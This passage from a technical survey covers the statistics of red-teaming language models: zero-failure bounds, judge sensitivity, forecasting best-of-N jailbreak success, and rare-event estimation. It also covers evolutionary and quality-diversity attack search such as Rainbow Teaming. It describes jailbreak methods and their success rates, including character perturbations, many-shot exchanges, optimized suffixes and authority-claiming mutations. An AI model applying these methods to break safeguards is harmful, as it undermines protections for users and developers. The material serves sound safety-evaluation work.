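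$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$, the intra-cluster correlation, is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. It is zero if members of a cluster are no more alike than strangers and one if they always agree. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives an effective sample size.

With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts built from 52 templates are equivalent to about 274 independent ones. Kaur advises against putting 274 into the zero-failure formula, which would give a bound of 1.1%, because the design effect is an approximation for variances and the exact interval needs a whole number of independent trials. A more principled method is a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. For the same 520 clean tests, it gives a bound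 of 0.82%. If the correlation were one, the ten prompts from a template would always pass or fail together, so there would be only 52 independent trials and the bound would be 5.6%.

Measured correlations can be well above 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts, using four models and five repetitions. The correlation within a prompt was 0.258 and the design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that allowing for related questions could triple the standard error of a model's test score, equivalent to losing eight-ninths of the sample. Neither study measured safety failures, so their figures only indicate how large the effect can be. At a correlation of 0.258, the beta-binomial bound for 52 clean families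 of ten prompts would be 1.2%.

The correlation describes how failures bunch together, so it can't be estimated from a run with no failures. The tester has to take it from an earlier run that did contain failures or from a similar model, or use a deliberately high guess. Drawing one prompt per template avoids the problem but requires more templates.

### One prompt many times, or many prompts once

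When the model samples its outputs, 520 queries can test 520 prompts once each or one prompt 520 times. If nothing fails, both runs give an upper bound of 0.57%, but on different quantities. Testing one prompt repeatedly bounds how often that prompt fails and gives no information about other prompts. Testing 520 different prompts bounds the average failure rate over the whole distribution of prompts, though some individual prompts may still fail every time.

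Pooling the two kinds of repetition is a well-known statistical mistake. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, calls it pseudoreplication, a term from ecology for treating repeated measurements of one experimental unit as measurements of separate units. The recommended remedy is to compute one score per question and then analyse those scores.

Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 shows how the failure rate per prompt can be confused with the rate per response. According to Kaur's analysis, Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that for four of them the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt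 as a failure, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, one of the four prompts produced harmful responses in about half of its samples, so harmful responses were concentrated on particular prompts. Users receive individual responses, so the unreported rate per response is more relevant to deployment.

A tester who wants the average failure rate and has plenty of prompts learns more from trying new prompts than from repeating old ones. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred is vulnerable, and that a vulnerable prompt produces a failure half the time. Sending 500 prompts once each finds no failure 8% of the time. Sending 100 prompts five times each uses the same number of queries but finds no failure 38% of the time, because the hundred prompts may well include no vulnerable ones. Repeats are worthwhile when the tester is interested in those particular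 prompts, as in an enumeration, or wants to know what a persistent attacker could achieve, since the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of attempts.

### Attempts that are copies

Repeated tests of one prompt are independent only if something varies between them. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured best-of-N attacks with a hundred attempts per request. They found that for one attack, the hundred attempts differed only through numerical noise in the server, because the attack sent an identical prompt every time and the target model was set to temperature zero with a fixed seed.

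Every stored response was a genuine model output, so nobody could have spotted the fault by reading them. The team noticed it only when they counted the different prompts the attack had sent per request and found just one. An audit of 95 stored experimental conditions found the same fault in every condition that combined a fixed prompt with greedy decoding, including 6 of the 18 in the affected round. The team raised the temperature to 1.0 for both attacks and reran the whole set.

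When a run finds no failure, duplicated attempts make the evidence look much stronger than it is. A hundred independent attempts without a failure give an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence. If all hundred are copies of one attempt, they count as a single trial, and the bound is 95%.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues recommend a check that uses only the stored outputs. For each request, the tester divides the number of distinct responses by the number of attempts, then takes the median of these ratios over all requests. After the repair, the median was between 0.97 and 1.00 in the main experiments. A low median should trigger a warning rather than an error, because a safeguard that blocks a request often returns the same canned refusal each time. In one set of experiments, the median fell to 0.79 because the model was repeating stock refusals, although nothing was wrong.

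A high ratio doesn't prove that the attempts were independent, because server noise alone can change the wording of a response. A tester should also check the settings and the number of distinct prompts, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues did.

### Failures the judge misses

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two questions about any study that reports no harm: how many patients it followed and for how long, and how thoroughly it looked. In red-teaming, the thoroughness depends on the judge. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable outputs that it passes. If the true failure rate is $p$, the rate at which the judge flags outputs is

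$$p \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-p)(1 - \text{specificity}).$$

Epidemiologists use this expression to decide whether a population is free of a disease when the diagnostic test is imperfect, as in *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions*. For a clean run, the cautious assumption is that the judge never raises false alarms, because any false alarms would have made zero flags even less likely. The flagged rate is then $p$ times the sensitivity. With a judge that catches 80% of failures, zero flags in 520 tests bounds the flagged rate at 0.57%, and the true failure rate at

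$$\frac{0.57\%}{0.8} = 0.72\%.$$

To get the bound back down to 0.57%, the tester would need about 650 tests. European veterinary authorities plan surveys for lumpy skin disease, a viral infection of cattle, in the same way. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* assumes a blood test with 80% sensitivity and calculates that 106 herds must test negative to rule out infection in 3.5% of herds at 95% confidence. With a perfect test, 85 would be enough. Trial estimates of the sensitivity cited in the report range from 59% to 83%, and at 59% the survey would need 144 herds.

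Measuring a judge's sensitivity requires people to read outputs and decide which ones are failures. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that language models used as judges had low and unstable sensitivity, and recommends publishing a judge's sensitivity on a human-labelled sample of the same data. The sample must contain enough failures to be useful. If a judge catches 40 out of 50 known failures, its estimated sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% lower limit is about 68%, and dividing by that lower limit gives a bound of 0.84% on the failure rate. This bound combines two worst cases, so it is more pessimistic than its 95% label suggests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* raises the same problem for calculations that combine several rule-of-three bounds.

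If nobody has measured the sensitivity of a check, a clean run sets no limit on the true failure rate. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders, with an automated quality check on every conversation. The check flagged none of the conversations in one batch of 100. The rule of three would put the failure rate below 3%, but human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 distinct defects. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge model had written notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the developers had never connected its scores to the final verdict, which depended only on crashes and a few fixed checks. The study covers one product, and a single analyst confirmed the 23 defects. Even so, it is a reason to test the whole chain from output to final count by feeding in known failures and checking that they are counted.

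The usual correction for an imperfect judge doesn't help with a count of zero. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, set out for language-model judges, rearranges the expression above to recover the true rate from the flagged rate:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

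If a judge does better than chance but flags nothing, the estimated failure rate is zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity, so the estimator is useful only when the judge flags something. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a language model to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism, and corrected its results using the model's measured sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. A red-team judge with that specificity would wrongly flag about 17 of 520 acceptable outputs. If it flagged none, the tester should suspect a fault in the judge before crediting the model.

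Asking the judge again helps little because its mistakes tend to recur. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item by the same model gave about as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. Judges also miss some kinds of failure more than others. The ordering agent's check was worst at detecting defects that a reader could recognize only by comparing several turns of the conversation. An average sensitivity of 80% may therefore include a type of failure that the judge never catches, and even a million tests with no reported failure would put no upper bound on the rate of that type.

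## Can a small sample predict failures at a larger budget?

An attacker who gets a refusal can try again, even thousands of times. Few testers can do the same for every request, so it would help to run a hundred attempts per request and predict what a thousand would find. Researchers have made such predictions fairly accurately for budgets ten times the sample size. But the predictions depend on the requests that have not failed yet, and a small sample contains little information about those.

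### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling makes small random changes to a request, sends it to the model, and has a judge grade the output, repeating until an output fails or N attempts have been made. For text, the changes are scrambled letters, random capitals and character noise, mild enough to leave the request readable. The attempts are independent, and the attack needs no token probabilities or gradients.

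Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, ran up to 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, and then read every output it had flagged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the unaltered requests when asked once. Best-of-N broke 41% of them within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. Luck played a large part: when the researchers resent prompts that had worked, only about 20% of the new outputs were harmful. Those models date from 2024, so the percentages are out of date, but later work builds on the shape of the curve:

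$$-\log(\text{ASR@}N) = aN^{-b}$$

This is a power law, with constants $a$ and $b$ fitted separately for each model. If $b$ is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts halves the left-hand side, which raises an ASR of 50% to 71%. Making a hundred times as many raises it to 84%.

To test the formula's forecasts, the researchers fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text and 4.6 points across text, image and audio attacks. The image and audio forecasts were for 7,200 attempts. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models that turned out to be easiest to break.

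### Why the curve flattens

If a request has a probability $p$ of failing on each attempt, the chance that it survives $N$ attempts is $(1-p)^N$, which shrinks exponentially. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this for individual requests in the best-of-N data and asked why the average over all requests falls so much more slowly. The reason is that requests differ. Averaged over the whole set,

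$$1 - \text{ASR@}N = \mathbb{E}\left[(1-p)^N\right].$$

Requests with a large $p$ fail in the first few attempts. Nearly all the remaining requests have a very small $p$, and the curve can rise only as fast as they fail.

The table compares two sets of requests, both with an average failure rate of about 1%. In one, every request has a 1% chance of failing per attempt. In the other, the rates follow a Beta(0.5, 50) distribution, so about a quarter of the requests have a rate below 0.1%.

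| Attempts per request | ASR@N, every request at 1% | ASR@N, rates from Beta(0.5, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 42% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 78% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 93% |

In the mixed set, 22% of the requests have no successful attack in a thousand attempts. A tester who measured the 1% average and assumed that it applied to every request would expect almost no such requests. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) proves more generally that, for a given average rate, differences between requests can never raise ASR@N above its value for identical requests.

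Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, for large $N$, the average follows a power law with exponent $b$ if the density of failure rates near zero is proportional to $p^{b-1}$ and, under mild conditions, only if it is. One model in the best-of-N data, Llama 3 8B, had no such tail. Every request produced a failure within the budget, and the model's success rate rose faster than any power law.

### From a hundred attempts to a thousand

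Forecasting therefore means estimating how many requests have failure rates close to zero. The obvious method gives a forecast that is too low. It calculates each request's chance of failing within $N$ attempts from its observed failure rate, then averages the results. A request with no failures in 100 attempts gets a rate of exactly zero and is forecast never to fail, even though many requests that can fail will not do so in 100 attempts.

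Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, fit a Beta-binomial model instead, with a separate failure rate for each request rather than each template. They choose the $\alpha$ and $\beta$ of the Beta distribution that make the observed failure counts most probable. A count of zero then suggests a low rate without fixing it at zero. Their preferred estimate starts from the measured success rate at a small budget $n$ and extends it:

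$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1 - (1 - \text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

For the mixed set in the table, ASR@100 is 42% and $\alpha$ is 0.5, so the formula gives 82% at a thousand attempts. The true figure is 78%. Feng and colleagues provide a correction for small budgets and large values of $\beta$. Here it adds 49.75 to both $n$ and $N$, which brings the formula's result to 78%.

The test covered the same 159 requests, with three attacks, two target models and two judges. When the method predicted ASR@1000 from 100 attempts per request, its average error over the twelve combinations was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method. Five of the combinations reached an ASR@1000 above 98%. For the other seven, the average error was 2.3 points and the largest was about 6 points, for random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, where the method predicted 82.5% and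 the true figure was 88.6%.

The forecast was too low in nine of the twelve combinations, and the main errors in the 2024 study were also underestimates. A tester can reasonably treat such a forecast as more likely to understate the risk than to overstate it. It is still far better than judging an attack by its first attempt. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random text changes did worse than a trained suffix generator at first but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt.

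Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already proposed a Beta-binomial fit. They explain that fitting a straight line to the early part of the curve works badly because all the points come from the same attempts, so their errors are correlated, and because the early slope may differ from the later one. They also direct more of the budget to the hardest requests, which provide most of the information about large $N$. Their method assumes that each attempt is an independent draw with a fixed, non-zero chance of success, so it does not apply to attacks that adapt to earlier replies.

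The fit also requires some failures in the small sample. If there are none, the best-fitting $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero and the forecast is no failures at any budget. The tester can then rely only on the zero-failure bound.

A developer may care more about the worst of a million different queries than about repeated attempts at one request. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates each test query's probability of producing the behaviour, fits a line to the ten highest scores, and extends the line to the number of queries expected in deployment. With only ten points, the forecast can change noticeably from one test set to another.

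### Is it really a power law?

Researchers disagree about the shape of the curve at large budgets. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report that a strong attack adds an exponential term:

$$1 - \text{ASR@}N \approx C N^{-\nu} e^{-\mu N}.$$

$\mu$ depends on the safest requests. If some have failure rates arbitrarily close to zero, $\mu$ is zero and the power law continues. If the attack gives even the safest request a minimum failure rate above zero, the exponential eventually dominates. The faster exponential curve appeared when optimized suffixes were added to requests for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, while results for a stronger GPT model under attack stayed close to a power law.

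*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) rejects the fixed power law and attributes the exponential to the finite list of requests. In 10,000 attempts on each of 400 requests, the exponent kept rising, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 once the budget reached the hundreds. Any finite list has a hardest request. Once the others have failed, only that request shapes the curve, and the curve for a single request is always exponential. If the hardest request on a list fails once in a thousand attempts, the curve will bend within a few thousand attempts, however many harder requests exist outside the list.

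Biroli checked this by recalculating the curve for random subsets of the requests. The bend came later in larger subsets, as it should if the length of the list causes it. A bend on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence for a minimum failure rate, although a strong suffix could still create one, as Halder and colleagues propose. Anyone who finds a bend can repeat the subset check without running more queries.

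Biroli's own model uses a log-normal distribution of failure rates across requests, which puts fewer requests near zero than a Beta distribution does. When it was fitted to 100 variations per request and extended to 10,000, its estimate of the share of unbroken requests was typically off by a factor of about 1.2 on two Qwen2.5 models, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta fit. However, the log-normal fit used 300 outputs per variation, or 30,000 per request, so it tests the shape of the curve but does not reduce the computation needed for forecasting. Most of the experiments also added noise to the model's numerical representation of the prompt instead of changing the prompt's characters, although a smaller check with character changes gave similar results.

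On the smaller Qwen model, the Beta and log-normal distributions were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts. A tenfold forecast from 100 attempts is therefore reasonable with either one, but a hundredfold forecast depends much more on which one the tester assumes. If the log-normal is more accurate, a Beta forecast will understate the risk, which would be consistent with the low forecasts in the earlier studies.

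The judge can matter more than the distribution. Of the same outputs, one of Biroli's judges flagged 4.4% and the other 0.3%. Human readers agreed with 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Some failures are too rare to appear in a small sample. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models without a jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 replies to each request from each model. Olmo-3-7B failed on 0.3% of the requests under greedy decoding, but failed at least once on 17.9% of them over the 10,000 sampled replies. For Llama-3.1-8B the figures were 1.6% and 74%. Measuring this by ordinary sampling took more than three million replies per model.

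Importance sampling reduces the number by drawing from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which failures are common, and then correcting for the switch. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the target model gives reply $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability under the proposal. With $k$ replies drawn from the proposal, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, h(x_i),$$

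where $h$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposal replies are failures, and that each was a thousand times more likely under the proposal than under the target. Each failure then counts as one thousandth, the total is 0.1, and the estimated rate is 0.1 divided by 1,000, or one in 10,000. An ordinary sample of 1,000 replies would have a 90% chance of containing no failure at that rate.

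Angell and colleagues built their proposal by steering the target, which means adding a vector to its internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. This requires white-box access. For most requests, 1,000 steered replies gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

The same correction works on inputs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that it can turn any red-teaming search into an estimate of a failure rate. A guided search finds far more failures than users would meet, so the correction weights each failure by $p/q$, where $p$ is the input's probability in ordinary use and $q$ is its probability under the search. The tester has to be able to calculate both, and $p$ is harder because nobody has a formula for the probability of a real user's prompt. Wu and Hilton avoided this problem by using artificial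 inputs whose tokens are independent.

Multilevel splitting divides a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. Six stages with a 10% chance each multiply to one in a million, and a few hundred samples are enough to estimate a 10% chance. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related method to replies that the model is still writing. For example, suppose there are 100 partial replies, each with a weight of 1%, and two seem to be heading towards a failure. The program replaces those two with 50 copies in total, each with a weight of 0.04%, and thins the other 98 to 50. If five of the copies end in failure and none of the other replies do, the estimated rate is 0.2%.

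This method generates all its text with the original model, so it needs no proposal distribution. It takes the warning signs from the model's internal activations, and choosing them poorly makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The tester can also rescore the stored replies if the definition of a failure changes.

Activation extrapolation tries to estimate the failure rate without finding a failure. It records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how much of the distribution's tail would produce the unwanted output. One version splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines them, so that 65,536 recorded activations give 4.3 billion artificial ones. Wu and Hilton show why this is useful with a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen hash is practically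 impossible, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate.

### Comparisons with known probabilities

Wu and Hilton tested these methods on events whose true probabilities they could measure. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input. In each case, the event was the model choosing a particular token as the most likely next token. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples per case and tested tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would produce less than one hit per token on average.

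Two versions of importance sampling did best. One used gradients to raise the probability of helpful tokens one position at a time, and worked better on the smaller models. The other adapted GCG into a random walk through whole inputs, and worked better on the larger models. Recombining activations came third, and fitting a bell curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token.

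That ranking depended on rescaling each method's output using the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice. Wu and Hilton did this because many of the estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring rule could not handle. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a scoring rule that accepts zeros and added a multilevel splitting method that searches activation space.

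Without the rescaling, importance sampling looked much worse, because it often found no example of the rarest tokens and returned zero. Recombining activations avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. Multilevel splitting came closest to the truth on average, although its errors varied more from token to token. When the scoring rule penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, multilevel splitting scored best on two of the three models and tied on the third. When the rule penalized underestimates heavily, recombination scored best because it mostly overestimated.

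For a safety audit, an estimate that is too high is usually less dangerous than one that is too low, so the second ranking may be more relevant. But multilevel splitting and recombination both use artificial activations, some of which may not correspond to any real prompt. The largest model in either comparison also had only four layers, and its failures were defined by a single token, so the rankings may not hold for a frontier model writing a long reply.

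### When the proposal misses a region

Importance sampling can give a precise but wrong estimate. Suppose a model fails on one reply in 1,000. In a tenth of those failures it complies at once, and in the rest it refuses first and then complies. A tester steers the model away from refusing, and the steered model produces many failures of the first kind and none of the second. The estimate settles at one in 10,000, a tenth of the true rate. Repeated runs will agree closely, so the tester can't detect the error from the results.

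The formula requires the proposal to give some chance to every reply the target can produce, but a very small chance helps little. Suppose the steered model refuses and then complies in one reply per million. In runs of 1,000 replies, 999 runs out of 1,000 miss this kind of failure and still give an estimated failure rate of about one in 10,000. In the remaining run it appears once, with a weight of 900, and the estimate jumps to 90%. The average over all runs is correct, but a tester usually has only one run.

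Angell and colleagues mix some of the target's own token probabilities into the proposal at every step. This makes every possible reply reachable, though some may still have a very low probability. Drawing a tenth of the complete replies directly from the target, and counting them in $q$, would cap every weight at ten. In the example, a run of 1,000 would still miss the larger group of failures 91% of the time, but a single hit would raise the estimate to about 1% instead of 90%. A tester can't detect a region that produced no samples from the weights alone, so they should also try a second proposal built differently.

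### The ceiling

Hughes and colleagues suggest that best-of-N may eventually break any request. Their formula would imply this whatever the data, because $aN^{-b}$ falls to zero as $N$ grows for any positive $b$. The Beta distribution has the same property, since it gives no request a failure rate of exactly zero. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* derives the limit without that assumption:

$$\lim_{N \to \infty} \text{ASR@}N = 1 - \Pr(p = 0).$$

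Requests that can never fail under a given sampler limit the share of requests that will ever fail, however many attempts are made. The paper constructs two sets of requests that look alike at first. In set A, the failure rates follow a Beta distribution with a mean of 10%. In set B, 53% of the requests each fail on 19% of attempts, and the others never fail.

| Attempts per request | ASR@N, set A | ASR@N, set B |
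|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| 10 | 52% | 46% |
| 100 | 90% | 53% |
| No limit | 100% | 53% |

A hundred attempts easily distinguish these two sets because the vulnerable requests in set B fail often. In general, no finite budget can prove that a request never fails rather than failing once in a billion attempts. A Beta-binomial forecast for a set like B would keep rising towards 100%, so it would be too high if the ceiling went undetected.

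The highest success rate that repeated sampling can reach depends on the sampler as well as the model. A best-of-N forecast based on random capitals and scrambled letters leaves out failures that other methods would find, such as translating a request into Welsh or setting up a long fictional conversation. When Hughes and colleagues put a long series of example exchanges before each request, they reached a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 274 attempts, while random changes alone needed about 6,000. A forecast fitted to the random changes could not have predicted this improvement. Once a curve has flattened, a tester will probably learn more from a different sampler than from more attempts with the same one.

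## What do evolutionary methods find, and what do they cover?

Evolutionary search builds new tests from earlier inputs that scored well, so it can reach failures that a fixed set of random changes would almost never produce. Many evolutionary systems also measure how varied their findings are and report the result as "coverage". The term has several meanings in this literature, but it never means the share of a model's failures that the search has found.

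### One generation

Suppose a tester wants a 20-token suffix with a low token-forcing loss and starts with a population of 100 random suffixes. The program runs the model once on each suffix to score it, then selects the 20 with the lowest loss as parents. To make a child, it recombines two parents, for instance by joining the first 12 tokens of one to the last 8 of the other, and mutates the result by swapping a token or two for random ones. Eighty children replace the 80 unselected suffixes, and the next generation begins. The first generation takes 100 queries and each later one takes 80, so 10,000 queries allow about 124 generations.

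The best loss never gets worse because the parents stay in the population. Recombination helps when one parent has a useful beginning and another has a useful ending, because a child can inherit both in one step. It helps less when tokens work only in combination with their neighbours.

Genetic search over tokens needs scores but no gradients, so grey-box access is enough. Its weakness is the number of possible mutations. With a vocabulary of 128,000, a 20-token suffix has about 2.6 million single-token replacements, and 80 children cover only a tiny fraction of them. Without token probabilities, the choice among suffixes that all led to refusals would also be arbitrary.

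Prompt fuzzers apply the same loop to whole prompts. Fuzzing is a software-testing method that feeds a program many automatically generated inputs, often by altering a few valid examples called seeds. GPTFuzzer, an early fuzzer for language models, mutates seed templates to find new variants, according to *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026). These mutations are larger than token swaps and usually leave the text readable. *Manifold of Failure* (Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses six kinds. Half the time, it makes a prompt more or less indirect or changes how much authority the speaker claims. Otherwise, it paraphrases the prompt, replaces names and nouns, appends a short adversarial string, combines two parents, or blends two prompts numerically and turns the result back into text.

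A search that selects only for harmfulness tends to fill its population with variants of one failure. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that selecting on a single harmfulness score can keep favoring one effective family of attacks.

### Rainbow Teaming and the archive

Quality-diversity search prevents this by making candidates compete only with others of the same kind. The standard algorithm, MAP-Elites (2015), divides the possible inputs into a grid of cells and keeps the best input found so far in each. A mediocre attack survives if it is the best in its cell, and may later be the starting point for a good attack in another cell.

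*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to language-model red-teaming. Its grid has ten risk categories, such as fraud, and ten attack styles, such as role play. Each iteration picks a random prompt from the grid and a different cell as the destination, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once for the new category and once for the new style. If the result is too similar to the original prompt, the program discards it. Otherwise the target model answers it, and a judge model compares that answer with the answer to the destination cell's current prompt. The cell then stores whichever prompt produced the more unsafe answer.

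After 2,000 iterations, about 92% of the archived prompts worked against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% worked against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. GPT-4 was used to classify what was unsafe. In a check on 100 pairs, its labels matched those of human raters 81% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. The 92% and 98% figures are shares of the final archive, so they can't be compared with an ASR@N. A figure of 92% means the search found a working prompt for about 92 of the 100 combinations.

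The search did worse when it wrote each prompt from scratch instead of drawing on the archive, and also when it mutated prompts only within their own cells. This suggests that an attack that works for one kind of harm is a useful starting point for another.

The designer still chooses the grid, and later systems change it in different ways. *RainbowPlus* (2025) lets each cell store every prompt that passes a quality threshold, instead of only the best one. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) evolves labelled combinations of strategy and encoding rather than the text of prompts, which makes the search space smaller and easier for people to read. *Incremental Speciation* has no preset grid and groups prompts into species by the similarity of their text. The designer doesn't have to name the categories in advance, but two prompts with different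 wording may still exploit the same weakness.

### What "coverage" counts

Munshi and colleagues define coverage as the share of cells that contain any prompt at all. Their grid has 625 cells, arranged by how indirect a prompt is and how much authority it claims, and they count cells with a harm score above 0.5 separately. On GPT-5-Mini, the search filled 72% of the cells and found no failures. On GPT-OSS-20B, the two counts ranked the methods differently, although every method had 15,000 queries:

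| Method on GPT-OSS-20B | Cells filled | Cells with a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 | 3 |
| TAP | 160 | 68 |
| GCG | 217 | 0 |
| MAP-Elites | 227 | 146 |
| PAIR | 395 | 73 |

PAIR covered far more of the grid than MAP-Elites but found failures in half as many cells. Even the second column favours MAP-Elites, because half of its mutations are designed to move prompts along the grid's axes, while the other methods aren't designed to spread out over the grid. Some neighbouring cells may also differ only by scoring noise, because a language model places each prompt by scoring it from 0 to 1 on both axes, and each cell is only 0.04 wide.

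The number of failures found also depends on the threshold. GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.50, so it had no failures at the threshold of 0.5. But its filled cells averaged 0.47, which implies that at least 70% of them scored above 0.4 and would have counted as failures at that threshold.

*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead measures coverage as the share of six risk categories in which at least one prompt scored above a threshold. Its evolutionary search rejects redundant variants, and on GPT-OSS-20B it found 47 vulnerabilities across all six categories. With the same budget, manual testing found 12, fixed templates 18, and a trained attack generator called AdvPrompter 23. The difference between 47 and 23 is more informative than the full coverage, because six failures, one in each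 category, would also have given 100%.

*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) offers clearer terms for coverage. Visitation coverage counts the cells where the search tested something, and exploit coverage counts those where it found a verified failure. Robustness coverage counts the cells where the tester has a valid upper limit on how severe any failure remaining after a repair can be. A search alone can't supply this limit, because the worst failure it has found in a cell may not be the worst one there.

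### Why 90% of cells is not 90% of failures

Imagine a model with 60 distinct failures that fit into a grid of ten cells:

| | Fraud | Malware | Privacy | Harassment | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 4 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| Misspelling | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 30 |

A search that keeps one prompt per cell finds a failure in every cell except the bottom right one. It fills 90% of the cells but finds only 9 of the 60 failures, or 15%. If the designer had not separated the two styles, the same findings would fill all five columns and coverage would be 100%. Failures that occur only in Welsh, or only after twenty turns of conversation, have no cell, so missing them does not lower coverage.

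The empty cell is also ambiguous, because it would look the same whether it held half of the failures, as in this example, or none. Rainbow Teaming's 2,000 iterations give each of its 100 cells 20 attempts on average. If 1% of the prompts written for a cell would cause a failure, 20 independent attempts have an 82% chance of finding none. Testers therefore need to publish the number of attempts per cell alongside the map.

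A filled cell can overstate how reliably its prompt works when the target samples its outputs, because the archive keeps the highest score, which may come from one lucky reply. As with successful best-of-N prompts, a tester has to resend archived prompts to see how often they work.

Shihab and Afrin prove that the fraction of cells a search covers sets no upper limit on the severity of the worst cell it misses. They also demonstrate this on a simulated grid of 576 cells with known severities. They ran MAP-Elites on the grid, then "repaired" every cell it had visited by setting that cell's severity to nearly zero. With 96% of the cells repaired, the worst remaining cell still had 62% of the maximum severity. As coverage rose from 55% to 82%, the severity of the worst remaining cell did not fall at all.

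Coverage does limit the average. If a fraction $\rho$ of the cells have severity at most $\varepsilon$, and none of the others exceeds $U$, then

$$\text{average severity} \le \rho\,\varepsilon + (1-\rho)\,U.$$

At 96% coverage in the simulation, this gives an average of at most 0.04, although one cell was at 0.62. The average weights all cells equally, so it is a poor guide to what users experience if most of them are in that cell. For a real model, $U$ must also account for repairs that make other cells worse.

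Putting an upper bound on the severity of attacks requires a way to measure the distance between them. If the attacks a tester has checked have severity at most $\varepsilon$, every possible attack lies within distance $r$ of a checked one, and severity changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, then no attack can have severity above $\varepsilon + Lr$. Nobody has a convincing value for $L$ or $r$ for a language model.

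Training on a varied archive of attacks also doesn't guarantee a better fix for the model. Samvelyan and colleagues found that training a model on their archived prompts made it more resistant to later rounds of the same attack. Shihab and Afrin found a similar benefit for process reward models, which score the steps of another model's reasoning, but they attribute it to adversarial training itself rather than to the archive's diversity.

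### Dividing the budget between the unknown and the weak

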